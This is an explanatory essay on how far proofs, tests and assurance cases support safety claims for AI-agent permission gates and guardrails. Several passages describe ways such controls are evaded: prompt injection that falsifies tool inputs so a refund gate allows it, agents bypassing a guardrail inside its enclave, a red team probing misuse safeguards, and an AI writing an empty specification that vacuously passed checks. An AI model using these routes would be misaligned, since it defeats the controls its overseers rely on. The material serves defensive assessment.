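In the 1990s, a British team compared proof with testing while building SHOLIS, a system that advises a warship's crew whether a helicopter can land safely. *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, a paper on medical device software by Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that the team carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and 9,000 on the code, and found proof more efficient than testing at catching faults. In the team's own account, published in 2000, the advantage was clearest for the proofs on the specification, which found substantially more faults for the effort than even the most efficient kind of testing.

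The order of the work partly explains this. Proofs about a specification can begin before any code exists, when all the specification's mistakes are still there to find. Later tests aren't credited with faults that have already been removed, even if they would have caught them. Still, removing a fault early has the real advantage of saving the work of building on it. Perhaps the most useful lesson for the shop is that proofs about the requirements gave the best results and don't need a finished product.

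Malhotra and colleagues also describe NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers formally analysed its control software before launch and found five timing faults that, according to the developers, tests would not have caught. Similar faults still interrupted the probe's work in flight. Several of the paper's contributors work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so the paper's success stories may not be typical.

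Neither project is a reliable guide to what testing and proof cost in 2026. SHOLIS's engineers had to do by hand much of what an agent can now do overnight, and agents have also reduced the work of writing tests. People still have to decide what to prove and then read the result, and that work has decreased much less.

The table compares the four methods as a buyer of the shop's gate might meet them.

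| | Property-based testing | Fuzzing | Model checking | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass asserts | The property held on every input tried | The run produced no crash, hang or failed check | Nothing in the model, or within the harness's limits, breaks the property | The theorem follows from its definitions and axioms |
| Over which cases | Those the generator happened to produce | Those the fuzzer reached by altering earlier inputs | Every case up to the stated size | Every case in the theorem, often infinitely many |
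| What it typically misses | Rare values, exact limits and unusual timing | Wrong answers that cause no crash, and very large inputs | Faults that need a bigger system | Requirements that nobody stated, and code outside the proof |
| Cost | Writing properties and a generator, then seconds to hours of computing | Writing a harness, then continuous computing (six hours a day for each Cedar test) | Writing a model or harness, then seconds to hours of computing, and sometimes no answer | About 20 person-years for seL4; 102 days for xv6 with AI agents, plus computing |
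| How a pass can mislead | The property's "if" condition was almost never true | The harness used the component in only one way | The model left out something that the program does | The theorem was weaker than its readers assumed |

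## What "formally verified" means in products for AI agents

Buyers of safety products for AI agents usually see a vendor's web page long before they see a theorem or a test harness. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), a typical vendor page, advertises Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS promises both "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". These claims are compatible because the percentage and the guarantee apply to different steps.

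### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, explain the service with the example of a mortgage lender:

1. The lender uploads its lending criteria. A language model extracts variables, such as the down payment, and rules. One rule is that a mortgage with less than 20% down is not a conventional mortgage.
2. The chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate this into values for the variables: 30,000, 350,000 and "conventional".
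3. A solver compares the values with the rules. The down payment is 8.57% of the price, so the answer contradicts the rule, and the service returns "invalid" and names the rule.

The third step is exact. The solver returns "valid" when the rules and the facts in the conversation together imply the chatbot's conclusion, and "invalid" when they imply that the conclusion is false. If they imply neither, it returns "satisfiable", along with one scenario in which the conclusion is true and another in which it is false.

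This precision can be useful. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a park with complicated prices, where a chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough for a senior to get in during the low season. Admission at the ordinary senior discount costs $35.75 with tax. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents, each worth a dollar of admission. Using them reduces the discount, but with 15 credits the total is still only $35.34. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

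The first two steps depend on language models, and the solver cannot detect a bad translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls the guarantee from such systems "powerful but conditional". To catch mistakes, AWS has several models translate each answer and reports the answer as ambiguous unless the translations mean the same thing. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also treat agreement between two translations as evidence that they are faithful, though models can misread a text in the same way.

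### How Amazon measured 99%

An and colleagues started from a public set of questions about 59 documents. They kept the correct answers and made wrong ones by, for example, removing a condition or reversing a claim. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They ran each answer through the service three times, using rules that no person had reviewed.

| | Service said "valid" | Service said anything else |
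|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131 runs) | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers (558 runs) | 10 | 548 |

The 99% figure is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. There were 10 wrong approvals, so the exact share is 99.4%. An and colleagues call this "soundness", in a looser sense than the usual one. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, since a service that approved nothing would score 100%. They also report that the service approved 14.9% of correct answers.

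They made this choice because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, and because an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person. That is a sensible design for a bank. But the service recognised about one in seven correct responses on this test, and most people who read "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" would expect it to recognise nearly all of them.

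Buliani and colleagues instead write that when the service flagged an answer as valid, the flag was correct in over 99% of cases. In An and colleagues' table, 169 of 179 such flags were correct (94.4%). The higher figure may come from another run, and it could also be true of a real chatbot whose answers are wrong less often than those in the test set. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. At the measured rates, the service would approve about 90 of the wrong answers and 14,200 of the right ones, so 99.4% of its approvals would be correct. It would also withhold approval from about 80,800 correct answers.

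An and colleagues compared the service with a panel of three language-model judges that had to agree. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, while the panel approved 396, 30 of them wrongly. A random 179 of the panel's approvals would include about 14 wrong ones, so most of the service's advantage came from approving fewer answers. Unlike the judges, the service lists the rules behind each verdict, so someone else can recheck the logic.

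AWS's *Prove It, Part 1* tells startups that when an automated reasoning system finds an output valid, "There is no confidence interval." This is true of the solver but not of the translation, where 10 wrong approvals in 558 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.3% for the rate of wrong approvals. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat the same answers three times.

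Reviewing the rules helps. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the extracted rules. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while making their corrections.

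AWS is more careful in its documentation than in its marketing. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. The service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is real. The checks don't protect against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They return findings but never block an answer, so the shop's own code has to act on the findings.

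### Policy in AgentCore

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the service that puts Cedar between agents and their tools. It needs no translation when it makes a decision, because the agent's request already has separate fields for the tool and the amount. A language model may help an administrator turn English into Cedar rules, but the service enforces the rules without the model. AWS claims in *Prove It, Part 1* that enforcement "cannot be bypassed by prompt injection, hallucination, or bugs in your agent code". For requests that go through the gateway and rules about their fields, this claim has much better support than the 99% figure, because Cedar's developers have proved theorems about the engine's design and tested the running program against that design.

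However, an attacker may not need to bypass the rules if they can influence the data the rules check. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists what a rule can refer to, which is mainly the caller's identity and the inputs to the tool. The identity comes from a login token that the language model can't change, but the model writes the tool inputs. In AWS's example, the rule against refunds more than 90 days after an order reads the order date from those inputs. If a malicious email persuades the agent to enter yesterday's date for a year-old order, the gate will apply the rule correctly and still allow the refund. The shop can prevent this by having the refund tool look up the date in its own records.

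AWS has since extended its rules, and its documentation describes conditions that depend on earlier events in the same session, such as keeping a running total under a budget. Such a rule would stop an agent from making two $400 refunds on one order within a session, which a $500 limit on each refund does not.

A second extension makes some rules less predictable. Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of learned classifiers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (2026), Jinno tested a rule that forbids any prompt with a violence score above 0.2. The gateway blocked an English threat every time but blocked the same threat in Japanese in only three of four attempts, probably because its score varied around the limit. Cedar compares the score with 0.2 exactly,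 so the uncertainty comes only from the score. A customer who reads that Cedar is deterministic should therefore check which rules depend on a classifier.

Jinno also found that the gateway refused a request when it could not evaluate one of these rules. This is safer than how Cedar handles ordinary rules, which it skips if evaluating them causes an error.

The protection also depends on how the product is configured. Jinno's demonstration includes a rule that permits everything no other rule forbids, and it adds the rules with an option called `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. These choices are fine for a demonstration, but in production the rule would cancel the protection of default-deny, and the option could hide a warning about it. AWS also offers a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. An auditor should check the live configuration before relying much on the theorems.

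### Proofs about schemas and protocols

Raucle's *Proofs, Not Statistics* criticises security vendors for relying on the phrase "tested against 10,000 attacks". Raucle, an open-source project, offers proofs instead. One of its tools takes a schema, which describes the requests that an agent's tool accepts, and a policy, then asks a solver to look for a request that fits the schema but breaks the policy. A proof has the form

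for every request q: q fits the schema ⇒ q obeys the policy

In Raucle's example, a payment tool accepts transfers of up to a million, but the policy limits them to 100. The solver produces a transfer of a million as a counterexample. Once the developer tightens the schema enough, the solver finds no counterexample, and Raucle reports the policy as proven.

This proof compares two documents. It protects the shop only if some program rejects every request that doesn't fit the schema. The policy in the example also forbids payments to only one address, so a thief could use another. A related Raucle tool checks database queries that follow fixed templates. It can show that a query reads only the customer table, but not that the agent fills in the right customer's number. Raucle's stated claim, that "no string in this declared grammar violates this declared policy", stays within these limits,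 and its tools reject schemas they cannot handle.

Raucle's general point about sampling has some experimental support. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared methods on 832 small sets of medical rules, 612 of which broke a stated safety property. Testing each set with 1,000 random inputs or event sequences missed 43 violations, most of which required a particular series of patient visits. A solver and a leading language model each found all 612. The language model also raised no false alarms, but its verdicts on the 220 safe sets came without a proof.

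*We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (EMILIA Protocol, 2026) describes a product that requires signed human approval before an agent does anything irreversible. The company checks 26 properties of a model in TLA+ and 15 of a model in Alloy. Alloy is a language for describing how parts of a system relate, and its checker searches small examples. The company says this "proves the gate around the agent is sound, not that the agent is". It also says that the checks apply to the model and that the implementation can still have bugs. Few vendors state these limits so directly, but a reader who reads only the title will miss them.

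Three of the 15 Alloy properties failed at first, exposing gaps in the protocol. EMILIA Protocol closed them by adding *facts*, statements that Alloy assumes are true, and the model now has 35 facts. The real program has to make each of them true. The company reruns its checkers whenever the code changes, which is good practice, but this only rechecks the model and would miss a change to the program that wasn't also made in the model.

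Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that the approval was signed. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, few people refused the dangerous command, so a signed approval may be weak evidence that anyone thought about the action.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer who uses someone else's agent over the internet cannot see which safety software it runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Their system works as follows:

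1. The developer loads an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program into the environment, which computes a hash of the code. Changing even one line would change the hash.
2. The developer adds the private agent, and the wrapper passes its messages through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the environment signs a statement containing the hash of the code and a hash of the question and answer. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
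4. The customer recomputes both hashes from the published code and the conversation, then checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the customer's check caught every change. The system made guardrails and answers about a third slower on average.

The attestation shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it judged the content correctly. In the same experiments, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The other 46% of unsafe items would have passed with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for answers it fails to flag.

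In these experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only the code that called the guardrail. The customer had to trust the service to run the right model. Jin and colleagues let customers decide whether to trust such services. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the environment might bypass the guardrail.

Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, from the company behind much of the research, states that "proof-of-guardrail is not proof of safety", although its full headline promises that readers can now verify that agents are safe. Brown (2026), in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, makes the same distinction more generally, arguing that a guardrail may be part of a system's design, but showing that it works reliably requires evidence from tests. Brown's firm sells such tests, but the 54%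 figure supports the argument.

Attestation may be more valuable for a gate that already has a proof. The shop normally has to trust the vendor's claim that the server runs the version that was proved. If the vendor published the hash of the proved build, an attestation could confirm that the server is running that build.

### Verifying the framework around an agent

A framework is a program that connects a language model to its tools by reading the model's output and carrying out the actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a theorem about PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code. The paper's title describes the results as "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", meaning that the guarantees hold regardless of the model's goals or what it has learned.

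To achieve this, they describe the model in Dafny as a procedure with no body. It can return any value of a type called Action, and the verifier has to consider all of them. The theorem has the form

for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

where s is the state of the framework, e is the effect it produces and Π is the policy. When the policy forbids an action, the framework produces no effect. Moon and Varshney first prove the policy for a simple model of the framework. They then show that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one, so the policy carries over to sequences of any length.

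The Action type for PocketFlow has four variants. The policy lets the framework read files only in a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. Greater capability doesn't help a model exceed these limits as long as it has no other way to act.

Moon and Varshney list direct calls to Python, open network access, and faults in the operating system or hardware as effects that this condition excludes from the theorem. They assume the parser that turns the model's text into an Action works correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the model tells the truth. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the theorem still holds but restricts very little, so Moon and Varshney advise developers to keep the set of actions narrow.

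The file policy may also be weaker than it looks. The theorem requires each path to pass a test called `StartsWith` for the workspace folder. If the test compares plain text, as its name suggests, `/workspace/../passwords` passes even though the two dots lead out of the workspace. To prevent this, some other part of the system would have to resolve the dots before the test.

Moon and Varshney report a failure that safeguards missed in a system where AI agents wrote both the specification and the proof. One test program looked up documents, but the policy template had a list for tool calls and none for documents. In one run, the AI left the list of tool calls empty. The specification required every call on the list to be approved, which is automatically true of an empty list, and it passed all three checks designed to catch weak specifications. When the AI wrote the property without seeing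 the program's code, it recorded the document lookups as tool calls, so the requirement restricted them.

### What neural-network verifiers prove

A framework is ordinary code, but many guardrails are learned classifiers. A *neural-network verifier* can prove that a classifier's output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. For an input x and a distance ε, the statement is

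for every x′ in which each number differs from x by at most ε: class(x′) = class(x)

For example, suppose a tiny classifier blocks a command when its score, 2a − b, is more than 1. An input with a = 1 and b = 0.5 scores 1.5, so the command is blocked. If each number can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the classifier still blocks the command. If each can change by up to 0.2, the score can fall to 0.9, so the statement that the classifier always blocks the command is false for that range.

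Real networks are much harder to analyse. Many consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit can be doing either, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* notes that the verification problem is NP-complete in the worst case, meaning no known method is always fast. It also notes that exact verification does not scale to the largest models. The version of Llama Guard 3 that Jin and colleagues tested has eight billion adjustable numbers.

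A proof of this kind would also be of limited use for a guardrail that reads commands. On Linux, `rm -r orders` and `find orders -delete` delete the same folder but share little text, so a proof about the close neighbours of one doesn't cover the other. The proof also doesn't show that the original verdict was right. If the classifier wrongly accepts a command, the proof guarantees that it accepts the neighbours too.

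The arithmetic on the deployed machine can break the proof as well. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but processors round. In exact arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 1

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. If the processor subtracts first, the answer is 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so a score near a limit can fall on either side of it. In 2021, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find altered images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified the network against those alterations. Vendors also often compress a network's numbers to save memory, which creates a slightly different network that needs its own proof.

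Measured error rates therefore remain the main evidence of how well learned guardrails work, but they are informative only with a description of the test. Llama Guard 3 was tested on chatbot conversations and Claude Code's classifier on dangerous commands, so neither result predicts how well a classifier would do on the shop's traffic.

### Six questions about a claim

A buyer can test a claim of proof or verification with six questions:

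1. *Which statement did someone prove or measure?* "99% accuracy" turned out to mean that fewer than 1% of decisions were wrong approvals.
2. *Which artefact is the statement about?* It may be a model, the source code, or the build that is running.
3. *Which bounds apply?* These include the size of a search, the languages a service can read and the date of a test.
4. *Which assumptions does it need?* A vendor that cannot list any has probably not looked for them.
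5. *Who can re-run the check?* An and colleagues' test set is not public, so customers cannot repeat the measurement behind the 99%.
6. *What bypasses the component?* The answer is often another route to the same tool.

The table gives short answers for the products and research above.

| | Statement | Artefact | Bounds | Assumptions | Who can re-run it | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
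| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals; the solver's logic is exact | The service, with rules nobody had reviewed | English text that the policy's variables capture | The rules and translations match the text | Only Amazon for the benchmark; customers can test their own rules | Shop code that ignores the findings |
| Policy in AgentCore | No request succeeds without a permit rule or against a forbid rule | Cedar's Lean model, with tests linking it to the Rust engine | Requests sent through the gateway | The rules are right and the tool inputs are true | Anyone for Cedar; AWS for the gateway | A direct route to a tool, or log-only mode |
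| Raucle | Every request that fits the schema obeys the policy | A schema and a policy | Schemas that the tool supports | Some program enforces the schema | Anyone, since the code is open source | A tool that accepts requests outside its schema |
| EMILIA Protocol | No irreversible action happens without a signed approval | Models in TLA+ and Alloy | Small numbers of users and approvals | The program behaves like the models | Anyone, since the models are public | An action that never reaches the gate, or a careless approval |
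| Proof-of-guardrail | This guardrail code ran for this answer | The build inside the isolated environment | One question and answer at a time | The hardware, the cloud provider and outside services are honest | Any customer who has the attestation | Content that the guardrail misses |
| Containment verification | File reads, tool calls and step counts stay within the policy | A Dafny model of PocketFlow, compiled to Python | Four kinds of action | Every effect passes through the framework, and the parser and compiler are right | Anyone with the full proof files; the paper prints excerpts | Direct Python calls, network access, or an approved tool that runs any command |

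## How an assurance case sets out the evidence

Suppose the gate's vendor gives the shop four documents: a Lean proof about the gate's design, a differential test comparing that design with the running program, a fuzzing record, and an audit of the live configuration. Each document supports a different statement. The shop cares about a further statement, that its software will not carry out a forbidden action. An assurance case sets out the steps from the documents to that conclusion so that a reader can find the weak steps.

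### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a *top claim*, a statement about the system that is either true or false. The *argument* breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it. The smallest claims rest on *evidence*, such as a test report, or on *assumptions*, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt any part of the case. When the top claim is about safety, engineers usually call the case a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

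Engineers mostly draw these cases in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three terms in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, calls a claim a *goal*, a step of reasoning a *strategy* and a reference to evidence a *solution*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each of these a shape and adds shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet supported, which is useful when a vendor's evidence covers only part of a claim. The standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

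### A case for the permission gate

The small case below for the shop's gate uses GSN's labels (G for goal, S for strategy, Sn for solution) but not its shapes.

```text
G1  The shop's software executes no action that the shop has forbidden
|   Context: live service, gate version 3.2, policy file of 1 December
|
S1  Argue over the four ways a forbidden action could get through
|
+-- G2  Specification: if the shop has forbidden an action,
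|       a forbid rule matches the request for it
|         (no evidence yet)
|
+-- G3  Code: if a forbid rule matches, the gate's code answers "deny"
|   +-- G3.1  The design does this for every policy and request
|   |         Sn1  Lean proof of requirement 2
|   +-- G3.2  The Rust program gives the same answers as the design
|             Sn2  Differential test: 100 million pairs, no disagreement
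|
+-- G4  Trusted base: the compiled gate does what its code says
|         Sn3  Fuzzing record: 30 days on the compiled gate, no crash
|
+-- G5  Placement: the software executes only what the gate has allowed
          Sn4  Configuration audit of 1 December
```

To check the argument, suppose the software executed a forbidden action. The gate must have allowed it (G5). But a forbid rule matched the request (G2), so the code returned "deny" (G3), and the compiled gate did too (G4). The gate can't have both allowed and denied the request, so the top claim is true if the four subclaims are.

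A vendor that supplied only the proof would have supported G3.1 and left every other subclaim without evidence. The other three documents support some of those subclaims, but nothing in the diagram supports G2. To support it, the shop's staff would have to compare the rules with what they want to forbid and test the rules on realistic requests.

Some goals in the diagram are also stronger than the evidence supports. In GSN, a link from a solution to a goal means that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. The proof comes close to establishing G3.1. But G3.2 is about all pairs of policy and request, and the differential test covered only 100 million. The fuzzing run checked only for crashes, not for wrong answers. The audit established only what was true on that day, for the routes that the auditor thought to check. The vendor should either narrow these goals or find more evidence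 for them.

The reasoning also has a fault. If a manager revokes a permission after the gate has allowed a refund but before the refund goes out, the software still issues it. G5 needs to include the claim that the permission is still in force when the action happens. A configuration audit can't establish that, but a model-checking result about the order of events could support it.

### What established standards credit

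Regulated industries set common standards for how much evidence is enough. DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers derive tests from written requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gate allows a request if a permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, so three requests are enough to test that decision: one that only a permit rule matches, one that no rule matches, and one that both kinds match. A gate with a bug in its matching code could easily pass all three tests.

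DO-178C, which dates from late 2011, lets formal verification replace certain forms of testing, according to *Testing or Formal Verification*. The details are in a supplement, DO-333. A proof can replace many reviews and some tests of code against its requirements, provided that the method is sound and the developer justifies every assumption.

An article in Military Embedded Systems on SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, describes two further duties for developers who use proof in this way. The first is to show completeness without test coverage, which can't be measured once a proof has replaced the tests. One way to do this is to show that the requirements specify an output for every input. The shop's original two requirements would fail this check, because they sometimes accept either answer.

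The second duty applies to proofs about source code. These count towards the executable program only if the developer shows that compiling the code preserves the proved property. Even then, the developer must still do some testing on the real hardware. The Lean proof of the gate's design would therefore count towards G3.1, but the vendor would still need evidence about the Rust program and the machine it runs on.

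NASA expected developers to need more help than DO-333 gave them, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples. NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents these examples for both applicants and certification authorities.

IEC 61508 grades the safety functions of electronic systems from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard's software tables grade techniques rather than requiring developers to demonstrate that rate directly. In the second edition, from 2010, the table for software verification makes no recommendation about formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Functional testing is highly recommended at every level. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify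 the choice to the assessor. A SIL 4 certificate is therefore mainly evidence about how people built and checked the software.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven levels of assurance, from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". EAL7 requires formal work on the security policy and high-level design, but it doesn't require proof that the code implements the design. seL4's proofs go further in this respect. Evaluators at EAL7 must still test the product and try to break into it.

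A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly. A separate document, the *security target*, states the claims they checked and the assumptions behind them. In 2002, Windows 2000 reached EAL4 against requirements that assumed non-hostile, well-managed users. A buyer who saw only the level would not have known that the evaluation excluded most of the threats a computer faces on the internet.

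### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, says the fire started when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He had led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Review also found that BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".

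According to the Haddon-Cave Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Review compared their work to archaeology because, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains, they searched for old documents that would demonstrate safety when they should have looked for gaps.

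Critics warn that the author of any safety case can start from the conclusion and collect support for it, producing a long document whose many cross-references make it look careful. The shop could write such a case for a gate that had run for a year without complaints.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod case was bad work and that a good one would have prevented the accident. The Review took this view, concluding that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks. This is plausible, since the danger came from fuel and a hot pipe, which anyone inspecting the aircraft for fire risks could have noticed. But customers would still need a way to tell careful work from careless work when both arrive as a thick report.

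Others have proposed changing the document's purpose by replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would start from what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. These researchers would rather have engineers build the case from the start of development, while they can still change the design in response to a hazard, because a case written after the design is finished is useful for little except approving it.

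### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the search for faults part of the assurance case. It requires *indefeasible* justification, which means that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Some doubts can remain, as long as the case's author has examined each one and judged it too minor to change the decision.

The first consequence is for the argument. In many safety cases, the subclaims merely suggest the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to imply it, with the help of a *side-claim* that states whatever the step takes for granted:

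(side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ subclaim₂ ∧ …) ⇒ parent claim

In the gate's assurance case, the step from the four subclaims to the top claim depends on the assumption that there are only four ways for a forbidden action to get through. Writing this assumption down as a side-claim lets a reviewer challenge it, and the revocation race is a counterexample. The author would then need to support a corrected version, for instance with a hazard analysis of the whole refund process.

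Each piece of evidence in an assurance case comes with two claims. The *measured* claim is what somebody observed, and the *useful* claim is what the observation means for the system. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with a story from the Second World War. American bombers that returned had more bullet holes in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that bombers hit in the engines had mostly not returned, so the engines needed the armor, even though the holes seemed to be a reason to add it to the fuselage.

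The shop could make the same mistake with the gate's log. Suppose the past six months of the log contain no forbidden action that went ahead. The measured claim is about requests that reached the gate. The useful claim, G5, is that no action bypasses the gate, and the log would not include one that did. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. The log would look just as clean if G5 were false, so it does not support G5. The shop could learn more by comparing the log with the payment company's list of refunds.

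Then there are the defeaters. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the evidence does not support the claim, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The author records each one and investigates it. A real defeater forces a change to the system or the case, while a false alarm stays on record with the reason for dismissing it. Until someone settles a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The shop's list might begin like this:

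| Doubt | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The test's generator rarely made a forbid rule match | G3.2 | False alarm: a forbid rule matched in 49% of cases |
| The gate skips a forbid rule if the order date is missing | G2 | Real: the refund tool now looks up the date itself |
| The agent still has a payment password from an old trial | G5 | Real: staff withdrew the password and repeated the audit |
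| The processor has a fault that nobody knows about | G4 | Accepted: the shop can reverse a wrong refund |

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a second team write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

These rules make it harder to produce a Nimrod-style case by accident, but someone can still follow them without seriously examining the case. People still decide which doubts are credible. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and an author could fill a list with doubts that are easy to dismiss. The paper recommends recording why each doubt was included or dismissed, so that reviewers can check the reasons.

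The standard also depends on people understanding the system. Bloomfield and Rushby say justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A team can achieve that understanding for a gate with a few hundred lines of code, but nobody has it for a large language model.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers and government institutes now write safety cases for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* said that existing models still lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe harms. For such models, a developer could make an *inability* argument, which rests on tests showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks. Once a model can do those tasks, the argument has to rest on something else, such as the safeguards around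 it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how that could work. Its top claim is that an AI assistant's safeguards keep the expected amount of large-scale harm below a threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a *red team*, whose job is to attack the system, tries to get the assistant to fulfill them. For each red team member, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then adjusts these curves for measures such as banning accounts, which it assesses separately, and extrapolates a trend from them.

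This claim suits imperfect safeguards because one successful attack does not refute it. Testing would have refuted a claim that the safeguards never fail. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system the Institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

The curves measure the safeguards only as the red team encounters them. If an older interface to the model skips the filter, a red team that works through the ordinary chat window will never find it, and its curves will look reassuring. The claim that every request passes through the filter is about conventional software, so the developer could support it as the shop supports G5, with an audit or even a proof about the code that routes requests. The developer would still need testing to show how well the filter recognises harmful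 requests.

In its *scheming inability* case, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind says a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that this model lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case that used Assurance 2.0 and took about four person-months. Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0, so the review also demonstrates the method.

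The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument and its possible defeaters, but found its top claim too vague to assess. The claim left severe harm undefined and did not specify whether "the AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. The second gap is the most serious for software safeguards, because nobody can check where a component sits if the case does not mention it.

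The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both accidents, a change with access to a critical system got past the ordinary controls without any stealth. The CrowdStrike example is convincing. The Knight Capital example illustrates the same mechanism, but the loss was below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm.

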